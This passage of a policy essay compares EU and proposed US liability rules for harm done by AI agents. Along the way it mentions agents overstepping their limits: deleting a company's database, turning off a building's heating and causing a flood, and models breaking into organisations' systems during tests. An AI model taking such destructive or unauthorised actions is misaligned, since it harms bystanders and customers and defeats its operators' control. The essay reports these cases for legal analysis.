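Marta has no access to the agent's training or test results. Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The company may have to compile existing records into a new document that she can understand. If the company refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

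Other presumptions can help her as well:

- The court presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. This includes a product without the activity logs that the law requires.
- It presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite the disclosure, Marta only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

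The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes more radical proposals under which courts would presume from the outset that an AI system is defective. The European Union stopped short of this because it did not want to reverse the burden of proof.

These rules should give companies a reason to keep records that a law requires. The incentive is weaker for other records, since a company can't disclose a log it never made. Disclosure may also discourage candid research into risks, as Ramakrishnan fears. Reed Smith notes that in many member states even a company's communications with its in-house lawyers aren't privileged, so a court could order their disclosure.

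Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make the presumption for difficult cases easier to obtain. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such national differences may lead to forum shopping, in which claimants choose the country whose law suits them best.

### Defences

A manufacturer of ordinary goods can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product left its control. A company that runs or updates an agent usually can't, because the product stays within its control for as long as it can supply updates. The company remains liable for defects caused by its updates, by machine learning within its control, or by its failure to supply necessary safety updates. Claims generally expire ten years after the product reached the market.

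The most important remaining defence concerns development risks. The manufacturer owes nothing if it proves that the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. This defence should be weak for failures that appear in tests. If a failure occurs in one of every 10,000 trials on average, a developer that runs 30,000 realistic trials has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The defence is stronger for a failure that needs an unusual combination of circumstances. Finland's draft law omits the defence, while Germany's and most other drafts keep it (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*).

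A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was careless, for example by not installing a safety update, but not because someone else was careless. If a European court applied this rule to a crash like McGee's and found the car defective, Tesla would owe the bereaved family the full compensation instead of a third. Tesla could then try to recover the driver's share from him, as far as national law allowed. This is close to the rule suggested earlier for careless users.

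Products placed on the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the old law, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial later modification may bring them under the new one. Where safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its first risk assessment, and also changes or increases the danger. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) criticises the similar test in EU safety rules because it assumes that changes are separate and identifiable, while agents may adapt continuously. The test also gives developers a reason to write a risk assessment so broad that it covers almost any update.

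### The losses that remain uncovered

Only people can claim, not companies, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The directive removes the old €500 threshold for property damage, but it excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, even if the owner also uses the data privately. A photographer could claim for a laptop she uses both for work and privately, but not for the files on it that she uses for both. Marta could not have claimed for her photos if she had had a free backup, because she would have lost no money.

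The directive also does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that a business selling an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for lost money, and that JPMorgan leaves the customer to bear its agent's losses.

PocketOS could not have claimed for its deleted database, because it is a company and the data were for work. Nor could Hugging Face, which is also a company. The law also does not cover the other harms: the stranger in Melbourne lost only a place on a waiting list, Moffatt lost only money, and the applicants in the Workday case allege discrimination. After the heating agent's flood, a family in a flooded flat could claim, but the shopkeeper whose stock was ruined could not, because she used the stock only for her business.

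This greatly weakens the incentive to make office agents safer. Suppose an agent causes €10 million of harm a year, of which the directive covers €1 million. Spending €2 million on better training would halve both the covered and the uncovered harm, which is clearly worthwhile. But the developer would save only €500,000 in damages under the directive, so it would need another reason to pay for the training.

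### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which might have supplied part of that reason. It would have made it easier to sue under national negligence rules, which can cover businesses and, in some countries, purely financial loss. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) explains the directive's main tool, a "presumption of causality". To use it, a claimant would have had to show that the defendant broke a particular EU or national law, that this negligence was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output, and that the output led to the damage.

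Under the proposal, if the shopkeeper could prove that the building-software firm had broken a rule requiring human oversight, and that the agent's decision to turn off the heating caused the flood, she wouldn't also have had to prove, using evidence from inside the model, that better oversight would have changed that decision. She would still have had to prove the breach, so the proposal would have rewarded precautions a court can check more than hidden alignment work.

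*Trustworthy Agentic AI* reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the Parliament and member states. The withdrawal was also part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The dispute has resumed since the Hugging Face break-in. In a parliamentary debate in October 2026, the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a "big mistake", and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a new act that would also cover development and testing. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) includes a discussion with Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, about the gaps the withdrawal left. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies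 whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its main law on AI safety. Her argument is stronger for prevention than for compensation, because a regulator can act before anybody is hurt, but a fine doesn't replace the shopkeeper's stock. The EU has also delayed a core part of the Act.

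Financial losses, harm to businesses, and claims against deployers and users who aren't manufacturers therefore fall under national fault rules, so results will differ by country. French courts, for instance, compensate purely financial loss much more readily than German ones, so a deployer could be liable in France for an agent's mistake that would create no liability in Germany.

### Developers, deployers and open-source software

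The directive gives developers the most reason to improve agents that people use at home or that can injure someone. Few people would sue over €900, but EU law allows representative actions, in which an organisation sues on behalf of many consumers. If 5,000 people lost €900 each, their combined claim would be worth €4.5 million.

A deployer that sells an agent under its own name has a strong incentive to limit the agent's permissions and choose a safe model, because it owes the victim full damages even when the model is at fault. A café that only uses an office agent isn't a manufacturer and is liable only under national rules. Very small firms can be manufacturers too. Januschewsky, who built an email app with Claude Code, thinks the new law matters more than the AI Act for small businesses that make their own software.

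Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, as does asking for personal data for most purposes other than improving the software, but posting code in an open repository doesn't by itself. A company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid service may be acting commercially, and so may not be exempt. It may also fail to qualify if its licence restricts what people can do with the model.

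If the French firm had built its agent from a volunteer's free code, the firm would be liable for defects in that code and the volunteer would not. This division is sensible because the firm earns money from the agent and can test the code before selling it. Because the volunteer earns nothing, liability would more likely stop him from publishing than make him test more.

But if Marta herself had installed a volunteer's free agent and run it on a freely supplied model, she would have nobody to claim from under the directive. She would have to prove under German law that one of the makers had been careless.

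## Four American proposals compared

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's directive. Members of Congress have proposed four different liability rules, but none had become law by early December 2026.

Two of the four proposals are Senate bills from 2025. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the RISE Act on 12 June, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September. The other two followed the Hugging Face break-in. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act by 1 October 2026, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). On 7 October Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, released the CLAIM Act as a discussion draft, according to her press release, carried by Targeted News Service.

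| Proposal | Who pays | Standard | For which victims | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | The developer, and in some cases the deployer | Negligence for design and warnings, strict liability for defective products | Individuals, including outsiders, even for financial loss | No defect, unforeseeable misuse, or a deployer's modification that was the sole cause |
| RISE Act | The professional who used the AI, under existing law | Immunity for the developer unless it was reckless | Clients and outsiders lose their claims against the developer | Published documentation |
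| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developer and operator | Negligence for developers, roughly recklessness for operators | Victims of hacking | Reasonable safeguards, or no reason to know the agent could hack |
| CLAIM Act | The developer | Strict liability | Outsiders | Reasonable care is no defence |

### The AI LEAD Act

Senator Josh Hawley saw no reason to treat AI differently from a defective toy car, whose maker parents can sue if it injures their child (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). Under the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a victim can win by showing that the developer designed the system carelessly, failed to give adequate warnings or broke an express promise about it. A victim can also win by showing that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold it, in which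 case the developer pays even if it took "all possible care".

The bill's definition of design includes training, testing and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" of the system, so a developer couldn't argue that nobody had designed its agent to turn off the heating. A victim making a design claim normally has to identify a reasonable alternative design, but a court may infer a defect from the accident itself if such accidents ordinarily result from defects. This inference is close to the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan proposes, and it would help where a court can't judge a developer's alignment effort.

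Drug & Device Law (2025), a law blog, points out that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. That matters little for models, since every copy is the same.

The bill also covers financial loss, so the driver who lost a day's work over the cancelled coffee order could sue. But only attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals can bring claims, so PocketOS and Hugging Face apparently couldn't sue, even though the bill's definition of a claimant includes corporations. The bill would also do little about internal tests, because its rules on defects apply to the product as it was at the time of sale or distribution.

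A deployer is liable like a developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it, but not if it is merely careless. In the heating example, whether the building-software firm would have to set permission limits therefore depends on whether it counts as a developer. If the firm wrote the agent around the AI company's model, it does, because it designed and coded an AI system. A court can then hold both companies to reasonable care, and the total cost falls to the minimum of $1,250. If the firm only licensed a finished agent, the court must dismiss it from the case as long as the AI company is in court and able to pay. The AI company then trains the model, but the firm has no reason under the Act to set limits, so the total cost is $1,300. State negligence law could still require the firm to set them, because the Act overrides state law only where the two conflict.

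If victims can't collect from the developer because it is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer owes whatever the developer would have owed. Suppose the building-software firm can choose between a trained model from a solvent company and an untrained one from a foreign company beyond the reach of American courts. The trained model costs $900 more per building, which covers $500 of training and $400 of remaining liability, and permission limits add $350, for a total of $1,250. With the untrained model, the firm would pay $350 for limits and expect to pay $1,000 in damages, or $1,350 in total, so it chooses the trained one. Without this rule, the firm would owe nothing for floods for which the foreign company was liable, and it would choose the cheaper model.

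The deployer can reclaim the money from the developer, but that right is worth little if the developer is bankrupt. Stand-in liability therefore works mainly by making deployers choose developers carefully.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would apply to every lawsuit filed after it passed, even over earlier harm. A developer that expects the bill to pass therefore has a reason to take care now, but the reason is weak if passage is unlikely. If the AI company were the only one taking precautions, training would save it $1,200 in damages under the Act. With a 20% chance that the bill passes, the expected saving is $240, less than half of what the training costs.

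### Bans on contractual waivers

The AI LEAD Act would also make contract terms unenforceable if they waive a victim's rights or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm the system causes. This would apply to a developer's contracts with deployers and to the terms users click to accept.

The effect could be large for a sole trader. In the example from the PocketOS section, a liability cap cut what the provider expected to pay from $100 a year to 48 cents. Without the cap, the provider would have a reason to spend much more on prevention. PocketOS would gain less, because it would have to rely on state law, which often doesn't compensate purely financial loss.

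The word "unreasonably" would let courts preserve customers' incentive to be careful. Courts could uphold a liability cap that leaves customers with losses an ordinary backup would have prevented, and strike down one that applies to failures only the provider can fix.

The ban may have a loophole, because it doesn't mention indemnities. A developer could remain liable to the victim but use its contract to make the deployer reimburse it in full. In the heating example, the AI company would then skip the training, the building-software firm would set limits to reduce its own bill, and the total would be $1,350. The Institute for Law & AI has urged senators to stop developers from escaping responsibility this way. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an AI safety nonprofit, would void any business contract that shifts a leading developer's liability onto others. It would still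 let a developer indemnify an airline, for example, because that moves the cost towards the company that trains the model.

### The RISE Act and other safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability if the company meets set conditions. The RISE Act, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill (*S. 2081*), offers one to developers whose AI makes an error while a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client.

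The developer must publish a model card, which describes the system's training data, tests and limitations, and a model specification, which sets out how the model should behave. It may withhold trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, and must justify each omission in writing. It must also tell professionals about known failures and suitable uses, and it gets no protection if it acts recklessly.

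The property manager in the heating example probably isn't a learned professional, so suppose a licensed engineer runs the building for its owner. The bill doesn't limit the immunity to claims by the engineer's client, so the shopkeeper next door would also lose her claim against the AI company. The company would publish its documents and skip the training. If the building-software firm were still liable for carelessness, the firm would set the limits and the total would be $1,350, compared with $1,250 under ordinary negligence if the court could judge the training. If the court couldn't judge it, the company would skip the training even without the immunity, so the immunity wouldn't affect safety.

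The documents themselves could improve safety. Suppose they showed that the agent takes drastic action mainly on freezing nights. The engineer could then review it only on those nights, for perhaps $150 a year instead of $1,600. If this still cut the risk to a quarter, his review alone would bring the total to $650, far below the total that training and permission limits achieve together. This is the best argument for the bill, and it fits Herbosch's view that responsibility should grow with a user's ability to make an informed decision. It also explains why the immunity covers only professional use, since a café owner is unlikely to read a model card, let alone act on it.

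However, the bill rewards developers for describing failures rather than fixing them. After discovering a serious new failure, a developer has 30 days to update its documents. It loses its immunity only if it misses that deadline and the missing update then causes harm. A developer that searches less thoroughly for failures will also have fewer to publish.

A safe harbour could instead require proof of good training. If an independent test cost $20 per building and only models with the better training passed, the AI company would spend $520 to be free of liability, the software firm would set its limits, and the total would be $1,270. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) discusses this kind of immunity as a "carrot" for companies that accept audits and disclosure. But a company that has passed the test gains nothing from doing better, so someone other than the developers would have to raise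 the standard as training methods improved.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Murphy's bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, which requires intent for a violation. In August, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) asked in *AI Gone Rogue* whether the Act could apply to OpenAI, or to Anthropic, whose models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests.

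*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that the new bill would make a developer civilly and criminally liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. This is a negligence standard. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley had earlier spoken of "reckless design", which would be harder to prove. Operators, the people or companies that deploy the agent, would be liable if they did so recklessly.

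The words "should have known" remove a problem with California's hacking law, under which a developer can benefit from monitoring its agents less. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, since it was testing their ability to do so. The case would depend on whether OpenAI had contained them properly.

Current federal law lets people sue over hacking that causes at least $5,000 in losses, including the cost of investigating and repairing their systems. A company like Hugging Face could therefore recover the cost of staff time that ordinary negligence law might not cover. But the same law bars civil claims for negligent software design. Unless the new bill makes an exception, developers will argue that poor safeguards count as negligent design.

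The flood in the heating example isn't hacking, so the bill wouldn't affect it. Suppose instead that the agent did the same $2,000 of expected harm by breaking into the shop's computers to turn its heaters down. If a court could judge the training, the AI company would train the model. The software firm wouldn't limit permissions, because failing to do so would be careless but probably not reckless, and the total cost would be $1,300. If the court couldn't judge the training, neither company would take its precaution, and the cost would stay at $2,000.

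Murphy wants executives to face prison in some cases, which could deter managers of start-ups that have too little money to fear damages. Limits on agents' hacking ability would hinder companies that use the same ability to find flaws in their own systems. Many side effects, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database, also involve no hacking skill.

### The CLAIM Act

Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the developer would be responsible for harm even if it had taken reasonable care.

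Supporters of such a rule give two main reasons. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that advanced AI poses a risk to digital infrastructure that no precaution can fully remove. Under a negligence rule, victims bear that risk.

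In the heating example, this is the same as strict liability for the developer alone, so the total would again be $1,300, or $1,250 if the AI company required permission limits.

The draft's focus on outsiders is sensible, because customers can at least choose another agent. Its focus on developers is riskier, because a deployer that leaves an agent with every permission would pay only if state law or its contract with the developer required it to.

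| Proposal | Situation | Precautions it buys | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Flood, and the software firm wrote the agent | Training and limits | $1,250 |
| AI LEAD Act | Flood, and the firm licensed a finished agent | Training | $1,300 |
| RISE Act | Flood, and a licensed engineer was the user | Limits | $1,350 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Break-in that does the same harm | Training | $1,300 |
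| CLAIM Act | Flood | Training, plus limits if the developer requires them | $1,300 or $1,250 |

The figures for the AI LEAD Act depend on the court treating the flood as a product defect, or at least finding the lack of training careless. Under the CLAIM Act, the court wouldn't have to find carelessness.

The totals differ by at most $100, but the choice of proposal would matter much more for harms that only better training can prevent.

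### The administration's case for liability instead of new rules

In September 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules would.

The economic reasoning behind Bessent's argument is sound. A regulator has to decide in advance which precautions developers should take, and its list may be out of date within months. A developer that pays for all the harm can look for the cheapest precautions itself and change them whenever its models change.

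But existing law doesn't make developers pay for all the harm. Victims usually have to prove carelessness, and they often can't recover financial losses. Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm. If Bessent wants creators to be liable for what they build, his argument supports the CLAIM Act more than it supports leaving the law alone.

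Existing law offers some help, however. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators on 30 September that judges can adapt state tort law to new situations and that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair practices. He still urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

Even strict liability can't replace every rule. It does little to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the developer owns, and it doesn't require anyone to report an incident. The administration seems to recognise the reporting problem. On 9 October its Super Intelligence Force, a new AI task force, warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm. It didn't specify the penalty for noncompliance, so companies can't weigh that penalty against the cost of a precaution.

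Federal policy isn't entirely consistent either. The Fulcrum describes a federal framework that would not hold developers responsible for other people's misuse of their tools and that warns Congress against open-ended liability. The two positions are compatible only if someone clearly distinguishes misuse from side effects. That would be hard to do when a user writes "get it done, I don't care how."

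### Ball's objection that liability could halt software's growth

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argues the opposite in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. He believes innovative American industries have often had some protection from lawsuits, and cites Covid vaccines, rocket launches and social media. Software companies have had such protection in practice, because they sell their products "as is" and courts mostly compensate physical harm. Ball thinks that software has driven American growth for at least two decades, and that tort liability could bring that growth to "a dramatic halt".

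Ball's examples show that protected industries can flourish, but not that they would have failed without protection. The fall in implant patents in the 1990s is stronger evidence for his view, though AI developers can improve their models, whereas those suppliers couldn't make the implants safer. The EU will provide a better test from 9 December, when its new software liability rules start to apply. The rules cover AI, although Ball wrote that they wouldn't. If he is right about the effects of liability, we should see developers start to withhold household agents from European customers, or at least charge them more.

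Ball defends the present situation with reservations. He doubts that the protection will last for AI, or that it should. He suggests, as one compromise, a safe harbour for companies that follow their industry's best practices. Companies could instead ignore the practices and rely on insurance, which would leave room for new methods. A reader from the car industry replied that American manufacturers already follow detailed safety standards and still get sued at home, so a safe harbour would probably need a statute.

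Ball's more original idea is to let AI systems negotiate a contract for each use of an agent. A florist might get a generous indemnity and a hospital a much smaller one, and in return the developer would be immune from tort claims. This could make bargaining worthwhile even for a firm as small as PocketOS. Another reader objected that injured strangers have no contract. Ball suggests that the contracts could include compensation for third parties, but the stranger would have no part in setting the amount, and the developer and its customer would both save money by keeping it low. To prevent that, lawmakers would have to require full compensation, which would bring back much of the liability Ball wants to avoid.

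Ball also accepts that liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes. His later draft statute would keep state common law, including ordinary negligence, while setting a single national framework for developers. His position is now closer to Bessent's than the essay suggests.

### The new Congress in January 2027

Bills that haven't passed expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters of these proposals will have to reintroduce them. Hawley and Murphy are staying in the Senate, but Durbin and Lummis didn't seek re-election, so their bills will need new lead sponsors.

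Democrats won both houses in November, which should help Trahan, who sits on the House committee that handles much technology law. Hawley will lose the chair of the subcommittee where he ran the September hearing. The RISE Act's prospects look worst. Its Senate committee was Commerce, whose top Democrat proposed a plan to address catastrophic AI risks on the day Trahan released her draft, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

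Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and a liability law would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Bessent's position lets Democrats present strict liability as the policy he asked for. But at the September hearing, most Republicans other than Hawley were more worried about falling behind China.

Republicans may ask for limits on state law in return. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft combines negligence and strict liability claims against developers with federal rules that displace state AI regulation, according to Barnes & Thornburg. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would create a federal duty of care and also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

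Such a bargain could leave victims worse off. A duty of care gives developers a financial reason to prevent harm only if somebody can sue or fine them for breaching it. If the new law also displaced California Civil Code section 1714.46, a developer sued in California could again argue that its agent had acted on its own.
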